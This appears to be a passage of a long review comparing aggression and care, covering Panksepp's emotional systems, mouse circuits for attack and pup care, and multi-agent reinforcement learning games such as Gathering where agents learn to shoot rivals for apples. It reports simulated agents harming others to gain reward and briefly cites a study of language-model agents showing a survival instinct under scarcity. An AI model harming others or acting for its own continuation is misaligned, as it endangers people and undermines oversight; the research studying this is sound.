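By Panksepp's criteria, a primary system produces a characteristic, unlearned pattern of action and bodily changes. Only a few stimuli trigger it at first, and experience later connects it to others. In natural episodes, the arousal outlasts the stimulus that triggered it.

*Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (Davis and Montag, 2019) describes two tests that Panksepp relied on in practice. An electric current at one spot in the brain had to reliably evoke the same coherent behavior. The animal also had to treat the current as pleasant or unpleasant, for instance by working to switch it on or off. Since the current contains no instructions, the organization of the behavior must come from the brain itself.

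RAGE and CARE both meet Panksepp's criteria for a primary system, and neither needs the neocortex. Davis and Montag review experiments in which researchers removed the cortex of newborn rats. Six of eight females later raised litters, cleaning and suckling their pups normally, and the decorticated rats also showed most components of aggressive and defensive behavior. Panksepp's criteria only establish whether a system is primary and don't rank the primary systems, so they put attack and care on the same level.

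An older experiment on cats suggests a way to test whether aggression or care is more basic. Electric current evokes rage in a cat at three levels: the amygdala, the hypothalamus below it, and the periaqueductal gray, deep in the midbrain. Damage to either of the lower two levels abolished rage evoked from the amygdala. Rage evoked from the hypothalamus needed the periaqueductal gray but not the amygdala, and rage evoked from the periaqueductal gray needed neither of the others. By this test, part A is more basic than part B if A works without B but B fails without A.

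### Why CARE joined the list late

In 1982 Panksepp was convinced of only four systems, which he labeled expectancy, rage, fear and panic. He added LUST, CARE and PLAY in the 1990s. The order in which he named the systems does not by itself show the order in which they evolved, but Davis and Montag also place CARE late. They propose that SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR and LUST evolved first, and that mammals then acquired CARE, PANIC and PLAY.

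But the order of the list doesn't match that story. PANIC, supposedly one of the late mammalian systems, was already on the 1982 list, and LUST, supposedly one of the old ones, wasn't. Panksepp's research history fits the early list better. He wrote his dissertation on attack in rats, and in the 1970s he moved on to studying the cries of puppies separated from their mothers, which low doses of morphine quieted.

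Care may have evolved before mammals did. The medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, is important for parenting in both sexes of various species. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* (Bales, Finnerty-Haggerty and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal that this role goes back to neurons that early vertebrates used for guarding territory and eggs. One of the cell types that mice use for parenting is also linked to parental care in several species of poison frog. This comparative evidence can't establish how extinct fish behaved, but it makes it risky to assume that care began with the first mammals. It also suggests that guarding eggs and driving off intruders may have been closely connected from the beginning.

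Individual development also doesn't support the view that attack comes first, at least in behavior toward pups. Jamieson and Kohl (2026), in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, report that laboratory mice of both sexes abruptly start to care for younger pups between the 14th and 15th day of life, regardless of their earlier social experience. Attacks on pups become typical of males only in adulthood, apparently because puberty reshapes the circuits. These findings don't show when mice begin to fight each other.

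### Three kinds of attack

Panksepp's dissertation showed that electrically stimulating a rat's brain could produce two kinds of attack. Stimulating some sites made the rat attack another rat in an agitated way, while stimulating others made it quietly bite a mouse, as a predator would. The rats worked to turn off the current that caused the agitated attack and to get more of the current that caused the quiet biting. Later research attributed the quiet biting to the SEEKING system. Only the agitated attack belongs to the RAGE system, which Panksepp classed as unpleasant.

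Fighting for dominance is a separate case, because Panksepp found too little evidence to count social dominance as a primary emotion and considered it an acquired behavior.

All three are aggression-like behavior if judged by the harm they do. But an agent that attacks to get more food, such as the one that tags its rivals in Gathering, is more like the rat that bites a mouse than the enraged rat. So even if RAGE turned out to be the oldest emotion, we would learn little from that about harm as a means to food.

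### Switching attack on and off

*Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* (Falkner and Lin, 2014) traces the search for an attack circuit back to the 1920s, when researchers cut through the brains of cats at different levels. The cats hissed and struck out with a paw without provocation if the hypothalamus and its connections to the brain below stayed intact, but not if the cut ran behind the hypothalamus.

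Later experimenters evoked attack in rats, cats and monkeys with electric current. But current also excites nerve fibers passing through the area, and in the small brain of a mouse this gave misleading results. Current in what turned out to be the right place for evoking attack produced defensive behavior and could even break up a fight. Dayu Lin and colleagues avoided this problem with optogenetics. They used a virus to make neurons sensitive to light, then made them fire by shining light through an implanted fiber. They targeted the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, a cluster of neurons about 0.7 millimeters long.

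With the light on, male mice attacked females and anesthetized mice, which they normally wouldn't attack. Stimulated rodents have even attacked an inflated rubber glove. But a stimulated mouse alone in its cage only moved around a little more and made no movements typical of a fight. Stimulated mice also often broke off an attack when the opponent had its back to the wall. The cells evidently don't trigger a fixed sequence of movements, and Falkner and Lin suggest that they may raise the animal's motivation to attack.

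Silencing the same region stopped males from attacking each other, although they still sniffed and investigated one another. The important cells there have receptors for sex hormones. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* (Hashikawa et al., 2017) reports that destroying or inhibiting those cells suppresses natural aggression. Activating them provokes attack even in castrated males and males with a poor sense of smell, which normally fight less.

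This region is involved in more than attack. Weak light on its hormone-sensitive cells makes a male mouse mount other mice, and only stronger light makes him attack. The region is also essential for female sexual behavior. When researchers reactivated the cells that had been active while a mouse was losing a fight, the mouse behaved fearfully.

### Switching care on and off

The equivalent experiments on care center on the medial preoptic area. Damage there stops female rats from retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, without grossly impairing movement or perception. The most closely studied cells in the area produce galanin, a small signaling molecule. They make up about a fifth of its neurons, according to Kohl (2020) in *Parenting*.

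Miyamichi (2024), in *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, reports that mice of both sexes became severely deficient as parents after losing their galanin cells. Stimulating the cells with light kept virgin males from attacking pups, and Jamieson and Kohl add that it made both sexes groom pups more. Different branches of the cells seem to have different functions. The branch to the periaqueductal gray, the same midbrain region that rage depends on in cats, drives grooming. Another branch, to a region that releases dopamine, seems to control how much the animal wants to be with pups.

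Stimulation can misdirect care as well as attack. When researchers activated a larger, overlapping group of preoptic cells, mice carried rubber pups back to the nest. That group also affects sexual behavior, and Kohl considers it an open question whether parenting has its own circuits or uses general social ones.

The experiments on attack and care look much alike. In each, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus can start the behavior, the behavior is impaired without those cells, and activating them strongly enough makes the animal direct the behavior at an inappropriate target. There is no sign in these results that attack is simpler or more self-sufficient than care.

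### Why virgin male mice kill pups and later care for them

A male mouse that has never mated often kills pups he comes across. Miyamichi gives two evolutionary reasons. Killing another male's young removes competitors for food and space. It may also let the killer mate with their mother sooner, because nursing usually suppresses her reproductive cycle. Once the male's own offspring are due, the same behavior would risk killing them. According to Bales and colleagues, males living with a pregnant female attack pups less as the pregnancy goes on, and stop after the birth.

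The change in male mice after fatherhood is weaker evidence for the aggression-first view than it looks, because virgin males must already have a working circuit for care. They normally kill pups, and start to care for them only after mating, a pregnancy and the birth of a litter. But when researchers disabled the vomeronasal organ, a second organ of smell in the nose that detects certain chemical signals, virgin males stopped attacking pups and looked after them instead, without any practice. Signals from this organ must have been holding the care circuit back.

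Neuroscientists call this gating, meaning that the animal already has the circuit and other signals determine whether it operates. In learning, by contrast, experience changes what the animal does. The virgin male's killing doesn't show that care is hard to learn, since he can care for young the first time those signals allow it.

Virgin females usually care for pups more readily. Depending on the strain, some will groom, lick and crouch over the first pups they ever meet and build a nest for them, doing everything a mother does except nurse. But in some strains virgin females also often kill pups, and studies of them have shown how the brain controls which behavior occurs. One group of cells in the preoptic area promotes care, and another group, in the neighboring bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, promotes attacks on pups. Each inhibits the other. Blocking the connection from the care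 cells to the attack cells led females to kill pups, while activating it prevented killing. In mothers, the care cells become easier to excite and the attack cells harder to excite.

Researchers can apply the test from the cat experiments to such a pair of circuits. The medial amygdala passes on signals from the nose and is part of the pathway that leads to attack. Damaging it brings out parental care in male rats that would otherwise kill pups. In virgin male mice, damage to the care region, the central part of the medial preoptic area, makes them more likely to kill pups. Each behavior still occurs after damage to the other's circuit, so by this test neither is more basic.

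This result is about attacks on pups and may not extend to other fighting. Kohl reviews evidence that the two are separate. A group of cells in another part of the hypothalamus is active when mice of either sex attack pups, but not when males fight each other. Removing one signaling protein from the vomeronasal organ made males less likely to kill pups but more aggressive toward other males. The same mouse could therefore count as aggressive or not, depending on which behavior is measured.

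Aggression can also be a form of care. Nursing mothers attack unfamiliar adults that come near the nest, which harms the intruder but protects the young. These attacks depend partly on cells in the ventromedial hypothalamus, which become more excitable during lactation. The attacks briefly reduce the time mothers spend nursing and retrieving their young.

### What opens the gate

Hormones are the main influence in females. Estradiol and progesterone rise during pregnancy and change the galanin cells directly, making them less active at rest and more selective in their response to pups. When researchers deleted the receptor for either hormone from these cells, pregnancy no longer improved parental behavior.

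Males seem to rely more on oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in birth and nursing. Male mice that could not make oxytocin in the relevant part of the hypothalamus retrieved fewer pups, and activating the cells that release it led virgin males that would normally kill pups to care for them instead. In fathers, these cells receive stronger input from other parts of the hypothalamus. Miyamichi notes that nobody yet knows exactly which event in the male's life causes this change. Mating, living with the female and repeated contact with pups are candidates.

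Mandarin voles, whose males and females both care for their young, show a similar pattern. *A fine line between attack and care* (Rigney, 2024) describes experiments on virgin voles. Among those that attacked pups, activating the oxytocin cells made both sexes less likely to attack, and inhibiting the cells made attacks more likely. Among voles that already cared for pups, extra activation sped up retrieval in males but had no effect in females. Rigney suggests the females may already have been close to their maximum.

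Hunger can also make virgin female mice neglect or attack pups, because cells that signal hunger inhibit the preoptic area. The circumstances view would predict something like this, since scarcity shifts the same animal from care to aggression. But hunger did not have this effect on virgin females that had already spent time with pups, because that experience had made their care robust to food shortage.

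### What fighting teaches and what caring teaches

Animals learn something about both attack and care, but gating accounts for so much that it takes some effort to find what they learn.

Hashikawa and colleagues describe a task in which a male mouse can poke his nose into a port to bring a weaker male into his cage. Over weeks of training, most males learned to poke the port repeatedly and attacked the visitor as soon as it appeared. Silencing the ventromedial hypothalamus reduced their poking for a chance to attack, but not for water. A chance to fight can therefore serve as a reward for learning something new.

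The mice worked for access to an opponent they could beat, while Panksepp's rats worked to switch off a rage they had not chosen. These results seem at odds, but an animal may well dislike being enraged and still like winning.

Winning also makes further attack more likely. The most detailed numbers come from crickets, not mammals. In *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine* (Rillich and Stevenson, 2011), crickets that had won an earlier fight beat crickets that had never fought in 73 percent of 49 contests. In knockout tournaments with five minutes between rounds, the typical fight grew from about 6 seconds in the first round to 11 in the third, but fights didn't get longer when rounds were 20 minutes apart. Crickets also became more aggressive after meeting opponents that retreated without a fight.

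An effect that is gone within 20 minutes looks more like lingering arousal than learning. In rodents the effect lasts two to six days, according to earlier work that Rillich and Stevenson cite. An older finding in rats also points to a lasting change. After rats had repeatedly attacked under electrical stimulation, experimenters needed less current to make them attack on later days. Stimulation without an attack did not reduce the current needed.

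Care can be just as rewarding. Female rats press a lever to get pups, and in one comparison they pressed more for pups than for cocaine. Virgin females that at first ignore or avoid pups start to retrieve and lick them after repeated exposure, even if they have no ovaries. The change can last for weeks or months, and males also become more parental with exposure. In virgin female mice, dopamine cells fire most strongly during early contact with pups and less as retrieval becomes efficient, as expected of a reward signal used for learning. When researchers inhibited those cells during contact, the mice were worse at retrieving pups later.

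Virgin mice also pick up pup retrieval faster when they live with a mother, partly by watching her. Jamieson and Kohl interpret both exposure and observation as recruiting an existing circuit, so the mice may not be gaining much of a new skill.

These findings don't show whether experience strengthens aggression or care faster. The mice that poked for a chance to fight and the rats that pressed for access to pups differed in both species and task, and no one gave the same animal both options. The findings do rule out one simple version of the aggression-first view, which holds that attacking is rewarding in itself but caring for young never is.

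### Being helped, and helping without a reunion

Care for pups is a special case, since evolution has such strong reasons to supply it. Help between adults is a harder test.

Sun, Hong and Wu (2026), in *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*, studied grooming as a response to stress. They restrained male mice and then returned each one to a partner. In one group the partner could touch and groom him, while in the other a wire mesh kept them apart. Later each male met another mouse that had just been restrained. Males that had received contact groomed the stressed mouse more than those that hadn't, though the two groups treated unstressed mice alike. The difference remained one or two days after the first encounter. When a male later met the partner who had groomed him, the more grooming he had received, the more he gave.

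Having groomed a stressed partner had no such effect on the groomer, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that the response to a stressed partner is largely innate. Grooming doesn't seem to make a mouse more inclined to groom again, as attacking may do for later attacks. Females showed no effect of having received contact, but they had also received much less grooming.

Rats that free a trapped companion might only want company, a possibility that *Animal empathy reconsidered* also raises. In the usual experiment, the two animals spend the rest of the session together after the release. Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, removed most of that reward by having the trapped rat escape into a separate part of the arena, behind a clear divider with holes in it. Each free rat had 12 daily sessions,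 and the experimenters counted it as an opener if it released the other rat in at least a third of them.

Five of eight rats learned to open the door when the trapped animal was a cagemate, and four of eight did when it was a stranger of an unfamiliar strain. None of the eight rats that faced an empty box learned to do so. If the trapped rat made no difference, a split of nine in 16 against none in eight would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Rats were more likely to open the door the more often they had done so before, so opening was itself reinforcing. Rats with a trapped cagemate also opened the door faster over the sessions, while those with a stranger did not clearly improve.

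The divider still let the rats see, hear and smell each other, so the experiment did not remove every social reward. It also does not rule out an explanation that was a problem for the earliest rescue experiments, that the free rat simply wants the other's distress signals to stop. Brain evidence does suggest that helping can be separate from wanting company. Inhibiting the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system, made rats less affiliative, but they kept opening the door.

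About half the rats helped a stranger who gave them nothing obvious in return, which matters for the dispute over what care needs because a purely self-interested learner would have no reason to help. These rats could do it because another rat's distress, or the end of it, already mattered to them. The other half didn't help, so another rat's distress doesn't always matter enough.

### Hitting and helping in young children

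The evidence from human children is similarly mixed. The psychologist Richard Tremblay followed large groups of Canadian children from infancy and found that hitting, biting and pushing typically begin in the first two years. These behaviors are most frequent between about ages two and four, then decline in most children. Tremblay concluded that children don't need to learn physical aggression and mostly learn to restrain it.

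Helping begins at about the same time. In 2006 the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that most 18-month-olds spontaneously helped an adult they hardly knew, for example by handing back a dropped clothespin the adult could not reach. The children received no reward or praise. A later study found simple help of this kind at 14 months.

The ages at which aggression and helping appear overlap too much to show which comes first, and the studies used different methods. Tremblay relied largely on mothers' reports of everyday behavior, whereas Warneken and Tomasello set up situations in which a child could easily help, such as an adult dropping a clothespin. Fights over toys are probably more common in a toddler's day than situations like these.

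### Do these circuits produce emotions?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disputes Panksepp's account of what the circuits are. She argued in 2006 that there is no solid evidence for a set of basic emotions such as anger and fear. According to Panksepp, she holds that bodily measurements and human brain images do not consistently show a separate pattern for each emotion. She also holds that people naturally have only a general sense of feeling good or bad, and that they build particular emotions from it with the help of concepts and culture.

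Panksepp, in *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects*, replied that these are the wrong measurements. The circuits are intertwined deep in the brain and fire slowly, so scanners have trouble telling them apart. People also have to lie still in a scanner, so they can't sob or lash out. Stimulation experiments are better evidence because they show causes. Drugs also affect some unpleasant states more than others, which suggests that these states are not all one general bad feeling. Very low doses of opioids calm animals separated from their companions but do less for fear, while tranquilizers such as diazepam do roughly the reverse.

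He also thought that much of Barrett's position was compatible with his own. A young rat seems to fear only a few things at first, such as pain, sudden sounds and the smell of a cat. It comes to fear the sight of a cat only after a cat has threatened it. Similarly, adults would have learned most of what they feel angry or tender about.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux raises a different objection. He accepts that animals inherit circuits for defense and other survival needs, but denies that we can tell from their activity what, if anything, the animal feels. Panksepp quotes him in *Subcortical Sources of our Cross-Species Emotional Feelings and Psychiatric Implications* as writing that "We will never know what an animal feels". Panksepp replied that animals work to switch these circuits on or off, so the states must feel good or bad to them. He said that anyone who disagrees should show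 that rewards and punishments can work in humans without any feeling.

That reply is weaker than his answer to Barrett. A program trained by reinforcement learning also acts to gain reward and avoid penalties, and hardly anyone would take this alone as proof that it feels something. When an animal works to end a state, its behavior shows only that the state affects its choices.

The comparison of attack with care doesn't depend on who is right about feelings. Panksepp himself says that Barrett leaves room for inherited circuits that control behavior, and LeDoux accepts some too. The mouse experiments are a bigger problem for the idea that each emotion has its own system, since stimulating the same small region can produce mounting or attack, depending on the strength of the stimulation. But they leave little doubt that mice inherit much of the circuitry for both harming and helping.

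### What an old circuit says about learning

Even if attack had turned out to be the older system, this would not have shown that a learning agent acquires it more easily than care. A simulated agent has no preoptic area or vomeronasal organ, and it doesn't prefer a pup to cocaine unless its designers build an equivalent preference into the reward.

A behavior's evolutionary age might even suggest that it is hard to learn. A mother that had to discover by trial and error how to keep pups warm and fed would probably lose her first litter before she had learned much. Natural selection should therefore most strongly favor making a behavior innate when an animal that learned it slowly would die or lose its young. Care meets this condition because newborns are helpless, and attack meets it when an animal's first fight is to the death. Mice may be able to do both without practice only because their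 ancestors had no time to learn.

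## When simulated agents learn to attack each other

Unlike a mouse, a simulated agent starts without circuits for attack, so if it comes to attack others, training must have produced the behavior. The best-known case is Gathering, one of two games Leibo and colleagues published in 2017. Later researchers have added players, changed what a hit does, or replaced learning with evolution.

### The rules of Gathering

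Two agents share a small grid with a patch of apples. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a fixed time. Neither agent gains or loses points from this.

Each agent learns with a deep Q-network, which is a neural network trained by Q-learning. The network receives a small color image of the squares ahead of the agent and to its sides, with the agent shown in blue and its rival in red. Two layers of 32 units turn the image into eight estimates of future reward, one for each possible action. The game restarts after each episode of 1,000 steps. Training lasted 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

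At first the agents act entirely at random, so each fires its beam on about one step in eight. Because this exposes them to the beam from the start, they only have to learn whether using it is worthwhile. The share of random actions falls to a tenth as training goes on, but an agent that never rates the beam as its best action still fires it by chance about once every 80 steps.

Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness by dividing the number of shots an agent fired by the time both agents were in play. They varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a rival stayed away after being hit.

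### When removing a rival pays

A made-up example shows why both settings should matter. Suppose a patch yields 0.2 apples a step, split equally between two agents, and chasing and aiming at the rival takes ten steps. The shooter gives up the 1 apple it would have picked in that time. While the rival is away, the shooter picks the rival's 0.1 apples a step as well as its own.

| Illustrative case | Extra apples from removal | Apples lost while aiming | Net result |
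|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce apples, rival away for 25 steps | 2.5 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Scarce apples, rival away for 5 steps | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Apples so plentiful that only an agent's own speed limits it to 0.1 a step | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An agent gains more apples than it loses by attacking here if the rival stays away longer than the ten steps the attack took. The yield of the patch doesn't change that threshold as long as the agents compete for every apple, because doubling the yield doubles both the gain and the loss. The gain disappears only when apples grow faster than the agents can pick them.

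The trained agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or when a hit kept the rival away for longer, much as we would expect from this arithmetic. Scarcity seems to have a similar effect on agents built on language models, according to *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025).

Of the five measures of readiness, this result addresses the range of environments that produce attack. The range is fairly wide, and agents need no reward for hitting anyone, but attack fades where food is plentiful. The differences between environments mostly appeared early in training. When further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

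When Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful policies with aggressive ones, two aggressive agents took turns shooting and removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had the apples to itself. In most of the environments that were social dilemmas, an agent therefore did better by shooting, whether its opponent was peaceful or aggressive. The incentive could be greed, meaning the chance to take all the apples, or fear, meaning the risk of losing its own share.

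### Why bigger networks fought more in one game and less in the other

In Wolfpack, each wolf earns more from a capture when both wolves are close to the prey than from a lone capture. The rationale is that two wolves can guard the carcass from scavengers, while a lone wolf may lose it. Raising the bonus or widening the distance that counts as close produced more joint captures. The wider distance may have had this effect partly because a partner was more often within it by chance.

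The wolves found two ways to hunt together. Sometimes they met first and then went after the prey, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until its partner arrived.

*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) reports that larger networks shot more in Gathering at every level of scarcity, but hunted alone less in Wolfpack.

Leibo and colleagues attribute both results to the difficulty of the policies. In both games, the easier policy required less attention to the other agent. That policy was cooperative in Gathering and selfish in Wolfpack.

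The effect of network size is the finding that bears most directly on whether agents learn harm more readily than help. In Gathering, the smaller network was more peaceful, which counts against the idea that simple learners attack by default. In Wolfpack, the smaller network hunted alone more often, so the finding doesn't support the idea that they cooperate by default either. Leibo and colleagues would expect peace to be easier to learn in real situations that resemble Gathering, and selfishness to be easier in those that resemble Wolfpack.

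The finding covers only one measure of readiness, how large a network the agent needs to learn the behavior. Shooting and joint hunting require the same amount of added reward from designers, since each can earn the agent points of its own. The experiment compares shooting with peaceful foraging, and joint hunting with lone hunting, but doesn't compare shooting with joint hunting.

The explanation by difficulty is also an inference. Leibo and colleagues compared two network sizes but did not, for instance, test whether small networks fire as much as large ones when the beam is easier to aim. Larger networks may just be better at estimating delayed rewards, which would favor shooting whether or not aiming is hard. But this would explain Wolfpack less easily, because the reward in that game comes at the moment of capture.

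### Patient agents attack more

Agents with a higher discount factor, which value later rewards more, defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of shooting comes late. In the made-up example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 loses 0.96 apples in present value during the ten steps of aiming and gains 2.01 from the 25 steps alone with the patch. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses 0.65 and gains only 0.32. This less patient agent would lose out even if its rival never came back, because all the extra apples from then on would have a present value of only 0.35.

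Even the more patient agents did not learn to shoot when apples grew back faster than a single agent could collect them.

In Wolfpack, patient wolves hunted alone more often, and the reason is less obvious than in Gathering. Waiting for a partner also means giving up time for a larger reward later, so one might expect patient wolves to hunt together more. Leibo and colleagues explain only the Gathering result. The common assumption that far-sighted agents will be more cooperative fails in both games.

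Each agent learns from a store of its recent experiences, normally the last 100,000 steps. When Leibo and colleagues enlarged the store to a million steps, agents defected less in both games. In Wolfpack, more experience with a partner helped the wolves learn to coordinate. In Gathering, more experience improved agents' ability to dodge the beam more than their ability to aim it. The drop in firing may therefore be due more to targets being harder to hit than to agents lacking reasons to shoot.

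### Agents that first learn not to shoot

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which the agents create the scarcity themselves, whereas in Gathering the experimenters set it. Twelve agents pick apples on a larger map where, as in Commons Harvest, apples regrow more slowly as a patch thins out. At each step, a missing apple has a 10 percent chance of returning if more than four apples are nearby, a 1 percent chance if only one or two are, and no chance until the next episode if none are. A single hit removes an agent for 25 steps, again with no points for either side.

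Training went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful. The agents got no benefit from the beam and soon learned not to use it, while they became better at finding apples. They eventually became so good at this that they stripped the map and apples stopped growing back. At the low point, they picked less than half as many apples per episode as they had when they moved at random.

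The agents began fighting only after this collapse. From about episode 1,500, they learned that when few apples were left, they could shoot a rival and take the apples it would have taken. The fighting then gradually spread to conditions where apples were more plentiful.

In this game, agents left each other alone for many training steps before they began to attack. Attacking wasn't especially hard, since the beam is five squares wide and one hit is enough, but it brought no benefit until the agents had learned to forage well enough to run out of food. An experimenter would have concluded that these agents are peaceful if training had stopped after 900 episodes, but aggressive if they had looked only at the end.

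Attacking should also be less attractive when there are more agents. In the made-up example with two agents, the shooter gets all the apples its absent rival would have picked. If 12 agents share a patch equally, the shooter gets only an eleventh of those apples, because the others take the rest. If aiming takes ten steps, the rival would then have to stay away for more than 110 steps, instead of more than ten, for the shooter to gain more apples than it lost by aiming. The agents in this game fought even though removal lasted only 25 steps. They could probably aim in fewer than ten steps, and on a large map an agent competes for nearby apples with only a few of the others.

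As fighting increased, the group's total harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its earlier peak. Agents that were out of the game picked nothing, so the apples had time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode.

This makes it hard to call shooting in this game defection, which benefits the chooser at the group's expense. Perolat and colleagues compared policies that shoot with policies that don't, in groups of varying composition. Late in training, agents that shot earned more than those that didn't, whatever the mix. But the group did best when seven agents didn't shoot and the rest did, so some shooting helped the group, though agents had an incentive to shoot more than that.

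In another experiment, only one of the 12 agents had a working beam. It learned to keep the others out of one part of the map, moved around less than they did and collected more apples. It also left enough apples there for them to grow back, as an agent alone on a map had learned to do. The other 11 usually exhausted the apples elsewhere.

Inequality rose when all the agents could shoot and the map had walled regions with a single entrance each, because the first agent to learn to guard a region could keep most of its apples for a long time. On one such map, where one region was more fertile than the others, the agents that learned later never caught up. Inequality was lower on maps without walls or with several entrances to each region.

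### What a count of shots can miss

Beam shots are a convenient measure of aggression because a program can count them without anyone judging the agents' motives. The measure is imperfect because it includes misses, which harm no one, and because a hit may serve several purposes.

In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) trained agents on a similar harvest game in which an agent loses 1 point for firing and 50 for being hit. They connected the agents in a network and added the rewards of each agent's neighbors to its own. In most of the five-agent networks, at least one of the agents with the most connections was one of the two most frequent shooters and collected the least food. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as protection, since an agent that benefits from its neighbors' harvest has reason to drive off whoever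 is stripping the apples, even if it loses reward of its own.

One of the networks was a star, with four agents connected only to a hub. In two of five runs, the hub learned to protect the apples in this way. In the other three, it hardly fired, and the four outer agents competed with each other, shooting indiscriminately. The star network had the lowest total harvest of any network, partly because of those three runs. Counting shots is not enough to tell whether agents are guarding a shared supply or fighting over it.

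Both count as aggression-like behavior under the definition used here, because the victim loses points either way, but their causes differ. The protective shots resemble a nursing mouse's attacks on intruders. They depend on a concern for others that the designers added, so they are weak evidence about what purely self-interested agents learn.

Researchers also use the word "aggressive" for behavior that involves no attack. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) had two deep Q-networks cross a grid on intersecting paths. The agents received a large penalty for colliding and a small one for each step. They started from equivalent positions, yet one always learned to go straight and the other to wait or step aside. Reddi and Vinnicombe call the first strategy aggressive. It delays the other agent, but the agent using it never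 touches its partner and would be penalized if it did.

Which agent became the "hawk" depended on which one happened to reach its goal first during training. Chance seems to matter in larger groups too. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes 300 simulated populations that settled into 248 different dominance hierarchies, most of which appeared only once. The share of runs in which aggression appears is hard to use as a measure of how readily agents learn it, because a game with one hawk and one dove produces an aggressive agent and a yielding one in every run, regardless of how difficult either behavior was to learn.

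### The same game written as code

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) returned to Gathering but had a language model write the policy as a program, which all ten agents ran. The model revised the program three times, each time using feedback on the agents' performance. This feedback was only the average reward in one condition, while in the other it also included measures of the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, although the model was still instructed to maximize reward.

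With reward alone, the models wrote elaborate combat routines, but with the added measures they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never fired. The difference in harvest was small. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two models, the whole group averaged 4.58 apples a step with reward alone and 4.59 with the added measures.

Attacking could hardly have helped here, because all ten agents ran the same code. An agent that shot a rival took apples from one copy of the program to give to another, and wasted time doing it. Three revisions are also far too few for the trial and error that produced shooting in the original game. The models more likely got the idea of combat from their training text, or from the description of a game that includes a beam. The result is therefore better evidence of what a language model tries first than of what agents learn from reward.

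### Predators without a reward

In Gathering and the harvest games, designers gave the agents points for food. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) used no reward. Its largest simulated worlds held more than 60,000 agents, each with its own small neural network. An agent needed water, energy and a material called biomass to survive and reproduce, and each offspring received a slightly mutated copy of its parent's network. The agents learned nothing during their lives, so behavior changed only through mutation and selection.

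Agents could attack anything in a block of nine squares in front of them, and at the standard strength one attack was enough to kill. A dead agent dropped everything it carried, which the attacker could then eat. Killing therefore brought food directly, while tagging in Gathering only keeps a competitor away from food.

In a world 512 squares on a side, agents with the widest view of their surroundings attacked about half as often as blind agents did, 0.015 times per step against 0.032. But they made 0.73 kills per attack, compared with 0.31 for the blind agents. Multiplying these averages gives about one kill per 100 steps of an agent's life for both groups. Whether the sighted agents seem less aggressive therefore depends on whether aggression is measured by attacks or by kills.

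Bejjani and colleagues treat the more accurate attacks as a sign of specialized predation. They are more cautious about the blind agents, which sometimes also had high kill rates when they happened to crowd together. Sighted agents almost never formed such crowds, perhaps because they had evolved to avoid each other.

When an attack did only half the damage, so that killing a healthy agent took two attacks, the agents evolved to attack considerably less often, and populations grew larger. This is to be expected from the made-up example, since an attack that takes longer to succeed leaves less time for foraging. The frequency of predation therefore depended heavily on the damage value the designers had chosen.

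This study shows that attacks can appear without a reward for harm or even for food. But selection had a similar effect to a reward, because agents that killed and ate others had more resources to reproduce. Since no agent learned during its lifetime, the study is better evidence about evolution than about learning.

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) combined evolution with learning. Each newborn agent started with a random network and learned by reinforcement during its life, but it inherited its reward function from its parent. Evolution could therefore change how rewarding an agent found food, movement, or the sight of prey and predators. Predators could eat only prey, so hunting was built into the design rather than discovered by the agents.

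In most of Kanagawa and Doya's runs, prey evolved to find the sight of other prey rewarding, which led them to form groups. This evolved reward became more negative when they reduced the food supply, and more positive when they gave predators larger mouths, which made them better hunters.

The circumstances view would predict both effects. The second also fits the dependence view, since prey that are easier to catch have more to gain from a group. The prey had no means of hurting each other, so neither effect involves attacks between them. An agent that dislikes the sight of others will tend to keep away from them.

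### Worlds with a weapon but no gift

Agents in Gathering cannot give each other food, so we can learn little about care from their peaceful foraging. The same is true of the commons game with 12 agents, where an agent can leave apples to regrow but cannot direct them to an agent that needs them.

In the large simulated worlds of Bejjani and colleagues, the only act that resembles feeding is a parent's transfer of a fixed amount of its own resources to each offspring at birth. This transfer is part of reproduction, so agents cannot reproduce without it or evolve to give more to a hungry offspring. An agent's food reaches other adults only after the agent dies. Agents can, however, evolve to attack more or less often.

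Cleanup, the second game that Gao and Ventresca used, comes closer to giving agents both aggression-like and care-like options. An agent can clean a polluted river, which lets apples grow for everyone, and in Gallego's version it can also fire a penalty beam that deducts 50 points from the victim's score. Cleaning doesn't respond to a particular agent's need, but researchers could still use the game to track a harmful act and a helpful one in the same agents during the same training run. Gao and Ventresca analyzed shots only in the harvest game and cleaning only in Cleanup.

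## Why self-interested learners defect, and when they cooperate

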